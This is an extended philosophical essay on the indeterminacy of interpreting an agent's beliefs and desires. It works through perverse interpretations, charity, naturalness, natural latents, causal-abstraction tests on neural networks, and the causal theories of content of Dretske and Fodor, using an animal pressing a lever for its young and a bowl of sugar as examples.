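On the caring interpretation, the animal wants its young to eat and believes that the lever feeds them. On the cruel interpretation, it wants them to starve and believes that the lever starves them. On the indifferent interpretation, it doesn't care about the young and just likes pressing the lever. The animal presses in every case, and it has the same evidence whether the young eat or not, so all three interpretations fit equally well. A helper who could feed the young directly would have very different reasons to do so depending on which interpretation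 was correct.

Giving the animal a window onto its young doesn't settle the matter, even if it works harder when they look hungry, which seems to refute the cruel and indifferent interpretations. The worlds in which the animal looks through a window are not equivalent to the ones in which it never looks, so a defender of the cruel interpretation can treat them separately and say that the animal wants its young to be fed if it ever sees them and to go hungry if it doesn't. This fits the animal's behavior both with and without the window. More evidence makes the perverse interpretation more complicated without ruling it out.

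Dispositions don't help either, because Lewis's condition already covers whatever evidence the animal might have received. Lewis concludes that any fitting and reasonable interpretation can be turned into an equally fitting perverse one, such as one where the agent gives high credence to worlds where the future is nothing like the past, or one where it prefers worlds where everything it doesn't observe is horribly nasty.

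Lewis admits that his simplifications are severe, since they leave out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of the agent's logical ability, among other things. He conjectures, but does not prove, that a more realistic model would have the same problem. Perhaps the most serious omission is a brain with reusable concepts, since the animal may use one internal symbol for "fed" whether or not it is looking. We could still interpret that symbol as "fed if I am looking, and hungry if I am not", much like "cat\*". But unlike "cat\*", which left the truth conditions of the whole sentence unchanged, this interpretation changes what the animal wants for young that it never sees.

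Tying the algorithm to the senses therefore constrains the interpretation of some values much more than others. If a person only cared about how their food tasted to them, almost every relevant difference would show up in their evidence, and few harmful exchanges would remain. But when someone leaves money to a charity in their will, the outcome they care about comes after all their evidence and actions. To address this, Lewis adds requirements about what it is reasonable to believe and want, including a preference for natural categories over gerrymandered ones.

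### "Just more theory"

Many philosophers think that causation connects words to things. On one version of this view, which Putnam takes from Gareth Evans, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. If sugar is the dominant source of the beliefs that contain i1, then i1 refers to sugar, even if many permutations would also make those beliefs true.

Putnam had answered this reply in 1977, and he expanded his answer in 1980. Suppose we add a causal theory of reference to everything else we believe. The enlarged theory contains the word "causes", which needs an interpretation as much as "cat" does. We can reinterpret it along with the other words so that "'Cat' refers to whatever causes our beliefs about cats" is true even when "cat" refers to cherries. Putnam says that adding the causal theory is "just adding more theory". It would help only if what he calls "metaphysical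 glue" already attached "causes" to one definite relation.

Lewis replies that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. When philosophers say that causation constrains reference, they mean that a correct interpretation has to assign words to things that really stand in the right causal relation to them, not that it has to make their theory of causation true. If an interpretation assigns "cat" to cherries, and cherries do not cause our beliefs about cats, it breaks the constraint even if it makes the sentence "Cats cause our beliefs about cats" true.

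Lewis also explains why this reply can feel like cheating. Suppose a challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and the respondent names a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words in that answer got their reference. Repeating the answer looks like begging the question, and a new answer will meet the same challenge. Lewis thinks the respondent can't win under these rules, but that the original answer might still be correct, and its words might refer determinately because of the very constraint they describe.

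Lewis thinks that Putnam's argument does refute the natural idea that we fix the rules of reference ourselves by deciding what our words will refer to. Any such decision would consist of more words or thoughts, which would need interpreting too. A constraint that holds regardless of what we decide does not have this problem. Putnam thought his argument did not apply to verificationists like himself, who identify truth with what can be verified, or to Platonists, who believe in mysterious powers of mental grasping. Lewis doesn't see why the Platonists should be exempt. If holding Nana the cat in our hands can't secure reference to her, he asks, why should it help to have her in the grasp of "our noetic rays"?

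Lewis has the stronger argument here, at least when the subject is somebody else's brain. The animal doesn't need a theory of reference, or even a concept of causation, for sugar to cause i1. Scientists who study it can state the causal constraint in their own language and check whether an interpretation satisfies it. A sceptic's doubts about what the scientists' own words refer to would also apply to their claims to have found neurons or a decision algorithm.

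Lewis's distinction establishes only that a constraint could fix what the symbols refer to, not which constraint does. Lewis himself doubted that it was causal, and the animal with the lever shows why causation might not be enough. Suppose the animal acquired its symbol for "fed" from seeing other animals eat. Its causal contact is with the cases it observed, and in those cases "fed" and "fed if I am looking, and hungry if I am not" apply to the same animals. A causal constraint can therefore be real and still leave open which of the two the animal wants for its young.

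## Rationality, charity and naturalness as limits on interpretation

Most people would readily assume that the animal with the lever wants its young to be fed. The alternative, that it wants them fed while it is looking and hungry while it isn't, is bizarre. Several philosophers have tried to turn this reaction into the principle that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most reasonable.

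### Davidson and Lewis on radical interpretation

Quine used a mild version of this idea. He thought that if a translation has people asserting startlingly false things, the translator has probably misunderstood their words. Philosophers call this the Principle of Charity. Donald Davidson strengthened it, holding that we can't interpret people at all unless we assume they are largely rational and most of their beliefs are true.

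Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, describe radical interpretation, Davidson's method for interpreting a stranger from scratch. The interpreter first works out which sentences the stranger holds true, without knowing what they mean, by watching how she chooses between sentences. The interpreter then looks for meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible. If she holds "Gavagai" true whenever a rabbit goes by, the interpreter would translate it as "there is a rabbit" rather than "there is a fox", which would make her wrong nearly every time.

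Lewis's problem about Karl was wider, since it covered beliefs and desires as well as meanings. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) proposed six principles for solving it. Four of them involve Karl's language, so only two apply to an animal that doesn't speak.

- The Rationalization Principle requires beliefs and desires that give the agent good reasons for what it does. Of all the things it could have done at a given moment, the one it did should have the highest expected utility.
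- The Principle of Charity requires the agent to believe what it ought to believe and to want what it ought to want.

Lewis prefers a form of charity that allows for Karl's history over one that simply credits him with our own opinions. The same way of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. The same basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. A charitable interpreter can therefore attribute mistakes. If an animal has only ever found sugar in white bowls, the interpreter will say that it expects sugar in a white bowl that we have filled with saccharin. Lewis includes the word "roughly" because upbringing also changes people's habits of inference and their tastes, so Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

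Lewis accepts that we have to use our own judgement of what Karl ought to believe and want, and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that three charitable people with different evidence and desires will interpret the same person in three different ways. This matters more for desires than for beliefs. An interpreter who thinks that everyone ought to want a long life will tend to attribute that desire to people who don't have it, and a helper who relies on the interpretation will then impose it on them.

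The standard of rationality is also lower than the formula of maximum expected utility suggests. Elliott argues that Lewis meant agents to be only rational enough to make sense, with plenty of room for error. A single foolish choice therefore does not refute an interpretation.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought examples like Quine's showed that the truth conditions of sentences don't settle the meanings of words. He also allowed that when nothing satisfies all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what someone believes or wants. He said that a proof that the known constraints permitted this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He presented this as a creed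 and gave no argument for it. It explains why he responded to the perverse interpretations he discovered later by looking for another constraint.

### How little coherence requires

Suppose we drop charity and require only that the agent maximise expected utility. This might still seem to rule out some behaviour. For example, an animal might choose sugar over saccharin, saccharin over fat, and fat over sugar. No utilities for the three foods fit these choices, because sugar would have to be worth more than saccharin, saccharin more than fat, and fat more than sugar.

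But an interpreter can divide the outcomes more finely. "Sugar when it could have had saccharin" and "sugar when it could have had fat" may count as two outcomes, which makes six in all. If we give a utility of 1 to each outcome the animal takes and 0 to each one it turns down, its choices are coherent. The same trick works for any fixed pattern of choices among known options.

Banning fine divisions of outcomes would be too strict. Suppose a guest takes the small slice of cake when only a small and a medium slice are left, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. Her choices look inconsistent if she only cares about cake, but they make sense if she doesn't want to be seen taking the biggest slice, because then taking the medium slice is a different outcome in the two cases. An interpreter has to decide which differences an agent could sensibly care about. Politeness qualifies,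 and the mere presence of fat on the menu probably doesn't, but the rule of maximising expected utility doesn't determine which differences count.

There is no obvious place to stop dividing outcomes, either. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's example of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on whether she drowns. Broome suggests that complete possible worlds are plausible candidates for outcomes that have value in their own right. But a complete world includes every detail of the situation, even which other foods were on offer.

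*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows how far this freedom extends for behaviour over time. It formalises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent is a stance an observer may take. The paper describes a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of sensor readings. An interpreter invents a teleo-environment, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step, the teleo-environment also produces a signal of success or failure, which the system can't see. It represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what the system is trying to achieve. The interpreter may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

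Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. Every deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is also the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. We can easily construct one by attributing to the animal the belief that any departure from what it actually does would make success permanently impossible. This attribution explains any deterministic behaviour equally well, whether the animal is pressing a lever or walking in circles.

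Requiring consistency over time does not remove the surplus, because if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after the next observation. McGregor and colleagues give an example in which two such updates attribute very different beliefs. A system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first move. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell X from Y. It only needs to succeed once, so its action only matters if it is in Y, and it should therefore take B.

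Two interpretations of what it believes at that point both predict action B. On one, it updates as though it knew that it hadn't yet succeeded, so it is certain that it is in Y. On the other, it updates in the ordinary way and is 90 per cent sure that it is in X, but it regards further successes there as worthless.

The framework identifies which attributions are consistent with the behaviour but doesn't rank them. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that limits on memory and computation might help separate better attributions from worse ones, but they have only begun to study this.

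### Exchanging probability for desirability

In the example of X and Y, a difference in what counted as valuable offset a difference in belief. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory allows similar offsetting in general, even if the interpreter knows all of the agent's preferences and agrees with everyone else about what each internal state refers to.

Jeffrey gives every proposition both a probability and a desirability, which plays the role of utility. When A and B exclude each other, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. As Broome explains, other versions of decision theory require people to rank arbitrary gambles, including absurd ones in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's agents rank only things that might happen, given what they believe about causes. Davidson and Lewis admired his theory for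 requiring so little. However, preferences determine probabilities and desirabilities less precisely in his theory than in the other versions.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out exactly how loosely. Take a proposition with probability P and desirability U, and choose four numbers a, b, c and d. The new values are

P' = P × (cU + d)

U' = (aU + b) / (cU + d).

These represent the same preferences if three conditions hold. First, ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the order of the desirabilities. Second, cU + d must be positive for every proposition, which prevents negative probabilities. Third, cU + d must equal 1 when U is the average desirability of everything that might happen, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If c is 0, then d is 1, so the probabilities stay the same and only the scale of desirability changes, as when we doubled the utilities and added 5. Otherwise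 the probabilities change too.

To try this on the animal and the unlabelled bowl, suppose that the animal thinks it equally likely that it will eat and that it will walk away. The average desirability is then 0.5 × 6.6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.8. One permissible transformation multiplies each probability by (14 − U)/8.2 and replaces each desirability with 28 × (U − 5)/(14 − U). (In Bolker's formula, a is 28/8.2, b is −140/8.2, c is −1/8.2 and d is 14/8.2.)

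| What might happen | P | U | P' | U' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats, finds sugar | 0.30 | 10 | 0.146 | 35 |
| Eats, finds saccharin | 0.15 | 2 | 0.220 | −7 |
| Eats, finds neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0.085 | −10 |
| Walks away | 0.50 | 5 | 0.549 | 0 |
| Eats (the first three rows together) | 0.50 | 6.6 | 0.451 | 6.05 |

The animal prefers eating to walking away on both interpretations. Compound propositions also keep their rank. For example, eating without finding sugar has a desirability of 1.5 on the original interpretation and about −7.8 on the new one, but on both it ranks between finding saccharin and finding neither. The animal's beliefs do change. On the original interpretation, it is 60 per cent sure that if it eats, it will find sugar. On the new one, it is only 32 per cent sure of this and 49 per cent sure that it will find saccharin. The new interpretation makes good outcomes less probable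 and compensates by making them more desirable.

Abram Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* pictures this geometrically. It draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is the event's probability and whose height is that probability times the event's desirability, so the arrow's slope is the desirability. If A and B exclude each other, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B. Rotating all the arrows together preserves the order of their slopes, provided that no arrow swings past the vertical.

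Demski describes a traveller at a fork who thinks two worlds equally likely. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a fairly nice village. Going left is the better bet because more is at stake in the first world. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller still goes left but now treats going left as evidence of being in the world with the swamp.

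Unlike the exchange of sugar and saccharin, this transformation leaves sugar as the best outcome, so a helper who fills the bowl with sugar is right on either interpretation. But the right choice can depend on the interpretation when the helper can only offer a gamble. Suppose the animal is about to walk away from an empty bowl, and the helper can keep it there for a 30 per cent chance of sugar and a 70 per cent chance of nothing. On the original numbers, the gamble is worth 3 and walking away is worth 5, so the helper should let it go. On the new numbers, the gamble is worth 3.5 and walking away is worth 0, so the helper should keep it there. Watching whether the animal accepts such a gamble would show which interpretation is right only if we already knew that the animal also put the chance of sugar at 30 per cent.

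Theorists have found ways to remove this freedom, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them helps a radical interpreter. Savage obtains unique probabilities by assuming that agents have preferences even over impossible acts, such as one with the same result whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. No ordinary agent comes close to having all these preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer", but an agent's choices could not reveal all of them. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions the agent finds more probable, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. The transformation is also impossible if desirability has no upper or lower limit, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like that.

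The looseness also affects Davidson's method. If one permissible set of probabilities gives a sentence 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, an interpreter who treats anything above 0.5 as held true will list the sentence under the first set but not the second. The interpreter then applies charity by maximising the truth of a different list in each case, and may assign different meanings.

Starting from a complete description of the brain helps here, because we can then see what changes the numbers. Suppose we feed the animal until it has little appetite for sugar, without showing it anything about the bowl. On the original interpretation, the desirability of sugar falls, say from 10 to 4, and the animal's opinion about the bowl does not change. On the transformed interpretation, its opinion about the bowl has to change too, because no choice of the four numbers reproduces the old beliefs from the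 new desirabilities. The animal would be revising its view of what is in front of it because it had eaten. Wishful thinking does occur, but an interpretation that has it happen at every meal makes the animal needlessly unreasonable, so charity counts against it.

New evidence about the bowl wouldn't have distinguished them. Each transformed probability is the original multiplied by a factor that depends only on desirability, so if the original probabilities are revised on new evidence by Bayes's rule, the transformed ones are too. The argument from appetite needs the further premise that a change in what a creature wants should not by itself change what it believes.

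### Reasons that coherence does not supply

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report Williams's proposal that an interpreter should assign the beliefs and desires that make the agent most substantively rational, or most responsive to reasons. Coherence concerns only how someone's attitudes fit together, so an animal that wants its unseen young to starve can be entirely coherent. Substantive rationality also depends on whether the agent has good reason to hold those attitudes.

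Williams had already objected that decision theory alone allows what he calls bubble interpretations, in which the agent gives almost no credence to events outside its immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. Such an agent chooses much as we do, since it treats everything it can observe and affect in the ordinary way. Responsiveness to reasons counts against these interpretations, because someone who has seen people walk out of the room and come back has good evidence that they exist in between.

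According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Hattiangadi has argued elsewhere that the proposal still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined. Using it to learn what someone values raises another worry. If the correct interpretation is the one on which a person's desires respond best to good reasons, part of what we report as their values will come from our own view of which reasons are good.

The worry is weaker where behaviour is informative. Lewis treats his presumptions about what people want as defeasible, so if a parent keeps passing up easy chances to feed a hungry child, we can drop the presumption that the parent wants the child fed. But for events that agents never observe, the interpretation of what they want depends almost entirely on the presumption.

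### Natural properties

Lewis added to charity a view about properties. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, by Brian Weatherson, notes that Lewis once thought set theory, applied to all possible things, was the only theory of properties anyone could need. On that view a property is just a collection of possible things, so "fed" has no advantage over "fed if I am looking, and hungry if I am not". In 1983 Lewis began to distinguish natural properties, which mark real divisions in the world, from arbitrary ones. Naturalness comes in degrees. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, Lewis would count negative charge as far more natural than the property a thing has if it either carries a negative charge or helps to make up a spoon.

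On Lewis's account, a charitable interpreter favours natural contents. Such an interpreter assumes that people tend to believe that things are green rather than grue, where a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. The interpreter also assumes that people want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, in that case, a life lasting an even number of weeks. Both desires fit the behaviour of everyone who has so far tried to stay alive, but the second is less eligible, in Lewis's term, because its content is so unnatural.

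Lewis applies the same reasoning to Saul Kripke's puzzle about "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 if either number is above a certain bound. Suppose a pupil has never worked with numbers that large. Every sum she has done fits both rules, and an interpreter can reread anything she says, or anything written in her brain, as an instruction to quadd. Lewis thinks she means addition because instances of adding are more alike than instances of quadding, and the definition of quaddition is "worse by a disjunction".

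A person can still intend to quadd. Lewis imagines someone who learns what "quaddition" means and decides to quadd to tease philosophers. But she has to make a special effort to intend quaddition, whereas someone intends addition merely by being in states that would fit either rule. Likewise, the animal with the lever would need something in its brain that distinguished being watched from being unwatched before we could credit it with the stranger desire.

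One objection is that nobody has explained what naturalness is. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes Lewis's distinction as more or less primitive. It could be an unanalysable division among properties, or it could rest on universals, which some philosophers believe are features that similar things literally share, or on a basic notion of resemblance. According to Dorr and Hawthorne, some philosophers have enthusiastically adopted this vocabulary, while others think it has made metaphysics much worse.

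Naturalness may not need a definition, since every theory takes something as basic. The lack of a measure is a bigger problem for reading values off a brain. Lewis admits that sharp lines between natural and unnatural properties fall in the wrong places. If we admit only perfectly natural properties, we leave out cats and cities, which we plainly have words for. We could also admit everything definable from perfectly natural properties in a finite number of steps, but that lets in gerrymandered properties. Lewis therefore appeals to degrees of naturalness.

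Naturalness helps most against interpretations that nobody was tempted to accept. Degrees of naturalness are enough to rank "fed" above "fed if I am looking, and hungry if I am not", since the second is built out of the first, but they do not clearly rank the ordinary candidates for what i1 means in the bowl. Sugar is a chemical kind, calories measure energy, and a sweet taste corresponds to a particular kind of receptor activity. A physicist and a physiologist might well order these differently, and there is no reason to think that the most natural of them is what the animal wants.

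It could also override the way people use their own concepts. Suppose a sailor who has always called whales fish, and worried about them, leaves money in his will to protect fish. The category of fish that excludes whales is more natural, at least biologically, but his usage favours the one that includes them. An executor who followed naturalness would exclude whales from a bequest he meant partly for them.

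Lewis wouldn't automatically accept this conclusion, because he weighs eligibility against everything else that bears on interpretation. An unnatural interpretation loses only when other things are equal. But he doesn't say how to weigh naturalness against use, and a small change in the weights could decide the whale case. Many things people care about, such as birthdays, good manners and the house where they grew up, are quite unnatural by scientific standards. If naturalness counted for too much, we would interpret people as caring about similar but simpler things instead.

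Weatherson offers four arguments against the orthodox reading of how naturalness enters Lewis's theory of meaning. On that reading, natural properties attract reference, so a word applies to the most natural candidate that roughly fits its use. Lewis's treatment of thought gives naturalness a less direct role, as part of what a reasonable agent would believe and want. This difference affects how we interpret the sailor. If we ask what it was reasonable for him to want, given what he knew about whales, we have no special reason to use the biologists' category.

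### Natural latents

A theorem in *Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, offers something like a definition of naturalness, at least for categories that people use to make predictions. It involves two agents who model the same surroundings. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but may explain those observations with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model includes but that nobody observes directly. The theorem concerns when one agent can be certain that the other's latent variables contain enough information to work out the value of hers.

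Her variable has to meet two conditions. For the simplest case, with two observations and no approximation, they are as follows.

- Mediation. Once we know the value of the variable, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy. We can work out the value of the variable from either observation alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation.

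To see why it is sufficient, suppose the other agent's variable also mediates between the observations, so that they are independent once we know its value. By redundancy, we can calculate the natural latent from either observation alone. The natural latent must therefore be independent of itself given the other agent's variable. Only a quantity with a fixed value is independent of itself, so the other agent's variable must fix the value of the natural latent.

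Suppose we observe the weight and cries of the animal's young, and each reliably shows whether they have eaten. "Fed" is then a natural latent, but "fed if I am looking, and hungry if I am not" is not. Knowing only its value doesn't tell us whether the young have eaten, so their weight still carries information about their cries. We also can't calculate its value from their weight without knowing whether the animal was looking.

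*Natural Latents* also suggests why brains might contain such variables. A natural latent carries only the information needed to predict some observations from others, which suits a system with limited capacity. It can also be inferred when individual inputs are lost, which suits a system with unreliable senses. These are reasons to expect brains to use natural latents, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

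The definition depends on a prior choice of observations. Suppose the observations are gerrymandered, such as "heavy if I am looking, and light if I am not" and a similar one for cries. Then the bizarre variable meets both conditions and "fed" fails them. The theorem therefore doesn't refute a permutation argument that also scrambles the observations. To refute that argument, we would first have to tie the observations to the senses, using something like Quine's stimulations or Lewis's principles of fit.

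Some values will also fail the redundancy condition. A widow may want her original wedding ring and not a perfect copy, even though she could not tell them apart by observing them. "The original ring" therefore fails the condition, but that doesn't make it a worse interpretation of what she wants.

### Finding the algorithm in the first place

Charity and naturalness help interpret a decision algorithm once someone has found it in the brain. Finding the algorithm requires matching patterns of neural activity to states such as i1, and this matching needs limits too.

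Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a formal version of the problem. They test whether a network carries out a given algorithm by looking for an alignment map, a rule that translates the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables. To check the map, they run the network on one input, replace part of its activity with the activity that another input produces, and see whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. If it always does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

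In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove that if the maps aligning a network's internal states with an algorithm's variables can be as complex as we like, then under reasonable assumptions a perfect map always exists. They also tested flexible maps on untrained networks with random settings. Swapping internal states between inputs still gave the result the algorithm predicted more than 80 per cent of the time. A sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself, so passing the test is no longer evidence that the network does.

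The problem disappears if we only allow linear maps, which compute each variable as a weighted sum of the network's activity. But the test can then miss information the network stores non-linearly, and linear storage is itself a hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Intervening inside a system and checking what happens is a stricter test than watching its behaviour, but it still doesn't single out an algorithm unless we first restrict the maps allowed between the system's states and the algorithm's variables. Anyone who claims to have found credences and utilities in a brain would have to say which maps they allowed, and show that those maps don't yield the same credences and utilities in a brain that doesn't compute them.

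## Causal theories of content and the disjunction problem

Quine's linguist matched words to the stimulations that prompt them, and Lewis's principles of fit match experiences to their typical causes, but both men also used other evidence. Causal theories of content hold that a mental state has its content because of what causes it, so i1 means sugar because sugar causes i1. If such a theory worked, scientists could interpret a brain by recording which things activate which states, without needing an opinion about what its owner ought to believe or want.

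Not every cause of a thought can determine its content, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a fox in bad light, a dose of LSD, a microelectrode or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" might each produce the thought of a dog, but the thought is not about any of them. Causal theorists disagree mainly about how to separate the causes that determine content from the rest.

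### Why the simplest theory leaves no room for error

Suppose scientists record 1,000 occasions on which the animal tastes something. They count i1 as "on" when the animal becomes nearly certain of i1. The numbers are invented.

| What the animal tastes | Tastings | Sweet receptors fire | i1 comes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 300 | 288 | 270 |
| Saccharin | 50 | 32 | 30 |
| Neither | 650 | 0 | 0 |

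As with the bowl, the simplest causal theory makes i1 mean "sugar or saccharin", so all 300 activations count as correct. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian states this theory roughly as the claim that a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol. Different numbers would not help, because anything that regularly activates i1 becomes part of its content.

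Jerry Fodor made this disjunction problem famous in 1984. It also arises when nobody has made a mistake. In Boghossian's example, a person's thought about platypuses leads to a thought about cows. On the simple theory, the symbol for cows would then mean "cow or platypus-thought".

The table also illustrates the distality problem. The receptors fired before all 300 activations, while sugar came before only 270. If i1 means its most dependable cause, it means that the receptors have fired. We could also trace the chain further back than the sugar, to the keeper who poured it into the bowl. A theory of content therefore has to pick the right link in the chain as well as the right thing at that link.

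### Dretske's learning period

Dennis Stampe, who began the modern debate in 1977, suggested that only causes operating under normal conditions fix content. This helps with misidentifying a fox seen through fog, but not with the animal's response to saccharin, which tastes sweet and makes the receptors fire even under normal conditions.

Fred Dretske offered a more elaborate answer in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He started from the idea that a state carries the information that there is sugar if sugar is certain given the state and was not certain before. Hardly any state meets this standard outside the laboratory, so Dretske required it only during a learning period. Suppose a keeper trains the animal with sugar and foods that aren't sweet, but never with saccharin. During training, i1 comes on only when there is sugar. Its content is fixed when training ends, so if saccharin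 later turns it on, the animal is wrong.

During training, i1 also guarantees that there is "sugar or saccharin", since that is true whenever there is sugar. Dretske therefore added, roughly, that the content is the strongest condition the state guarantees. "Sugar" is stronger than "sugar or saccharin", so i1 means sugar.

Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning. Children use a new word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they use it reliably, and an animal in the wild has no point at which its training ends. He also pointed out that i1 would have come on if the keeper had offered saccharin on the last day of training, so it seems just as fair to say that the animal learned to detect sugar or saccharin. We could reply that the keeper was trying to teach it about sugar, but the keeper's intentions themselves have content, so a theory of content can't rely on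 them.

If only the actual training matters, as Dretske might insist, then content depends on accidents of that training. Suppose the keeper always used a white bowl. Then i1 guaranteed "sugar in a white bowl", which is stronger than "sugar", so by Dretske's rule an animal that later finds sugar in a blue bowl has made a mistake.

Training doesn't solve the distality problem either. The receptors fire during training too, and if i1 guarantees sugar only through the receptors, it also guarantees that they have fired. Neither the presence of sugar nor the firing of the receptors entails the other, so the rule about the strongest condition does not select sugar over receptor firing.

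Jesse Prinz later combined Dretske's idea with Fodor's. He held that a concept refers to the kind of thing that first caused it, provided that things of this kind would also cause it in similar circumstances. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, imagines someone who forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. On Prinz's theory, he is wrong every time. Prinz could say that a new concept eventually replaces the old one, but then there must be a precise moment when applying it to crocodiles stops being a mistake. A helper that used this theory would reach the odd conclusion that an animal whose first sweet meal happened to contain saccharin wants saccharin for life, however much sugar it has eaten since.

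### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor suggested that some causal links depend on others, rather than looking for a special period in which only the right things cause a state. A fox can cause the thought of a dog only because dogs can, but dogs would cause it even if foxes never did. On his theory, i1 means sugar if it meets the following conditions, the last of which he added in response to criticism.

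1. It is a law that sugar causes i1.
2. If anything else causes i1, it does so only because sugar does, and sugar's power to cause i1 does not depend on the other thing in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of how the links arose.
4. Sugar has actually caused i1 at least once.

Sugar meets condition 1 if we allow laws to have exceptions, since i1 came on in 270 of 300 tastings. Saccharin and receptor firings also meet it, so the condition excludes very little. Fodor talked about laws because there can be laws about things that don't exist, so a thought can be about unicorns if unicorns would cause it.

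Condition 2 is supposed to solve the disjunction problem. Suppose the animal learns to notice saccharin's bitter aftertaste. Saccharin stops turning i1 on, but sugar still does. Suppose instead that sugar stops turning i1 on. If saccharin did so only by passing for sugar, it will stop too. Saccharin's effect on i1 therefore depends on sugar's, but not the reverse, so i1 means sugar.

But it is doubtful that saccharin depends on sugar in this way. If scientists altered the receptors so that saccharin still fit them but sugar didn't, saccharin would still activate i1. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that this holds generally, because part of the mechanism behind the link that supposedly fixes content is not shared with the other links, and removing that part would leave the others working. Replying that the altered animal could no longer mistake saccharin for sugar assumes that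 i1 means sugar, which is what the dependence was supposed to explain.

A well-placed electrode can also activate i1 whether or not sugar does, so the electrode's link to i1 doesn't depend on sugar's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists could probably activate almost any brain state artificially, in which case almost no state meets condition 2.

The condition also fails when a creature can't tell two things apart. People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could distinguish. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing the thought of jade would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa, so neither causal link was more basic. The link from jade in general was no more basic, because breaking either of the others would have broken it. So on Fodor's theory, the thought has no content. The same would be true of i1 if the animal couldn't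 tell sugar from saccharin under any circumstances.

Condition 3 deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training a bell does too. The bell's effect derives from the food's, but salivating isn't a thought about food. Requiring the dependence to hold now excludes this case, because a trained dog might salivate at the bell for a while after food had stopped making it salivate. But i1 may fail the condition for the same reason. If white bowls have come to activate i1 because they usually hold sugar, they may keep activating it for a while after sugar itself has stopped doing so.

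Condition 4 is meant to exclude things the animal has never met. Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, whose chemical differences from water would show up only in gravity too strong for any human to survive. Without condition 4, our word "water" would apply to ABC on a distant planet, because no possible human could call one "water" and not the other. Condition 4 excludes ABC as long as there is none here. But if there were traces of ABC in our lakes, Fodor's conditions would make them part of what "water" means, whereas we would regard them as an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold. Because condition 4 requires real instances, it also rules out a simple concept of a unicorn, so Fodor has to say that the concept is built from others, such as those of a horse and a horn.

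Boghossian's main objection concerns the idea of dependence. Fodor sometimes explained dependence by comparing possible situations, though he distrusted such explanations. On this account, i1 means sugar if some situation where only sugar causes i1 is closer to reality than any where other things cause it and sugar does not. Closeness has to be measured without using meanings, since the account is supposed to explain meaning. If one small mutation would make the animal's receptors respond only to saccharin, while responding only to sugar would require a completely different tongue, then the saccharin situation is physically closer, and the account implies that i1 means saccharin.

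Fodor answered, in the case of "water", that people are disposed to use the word only for stuff of the same kind as their local samples. A situation in which "water" applied only to a lookalike would also require a change in that disposition, so it is further from the actual one. Boghossian replies that this works only if the other changes in the two situations being compared are equally large, and nothing guarantees that. Fodor's answer is even harder to defend for the animal, which may have no disposition to track kinds of stuff at all.

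The distality problem also returns. Suppose sugar activates i1 through a single pattern of receptor firing. If we break the link between the pattern and i1, sugar can no longer activate i1. But if we change sugar's taste so that it no longer produces the pattern, the pattern still activates i1 whenever it occurs. Sugar's link to i1 therefore depends on the pattern's link, but not vice versa, so i1 means the pattern.

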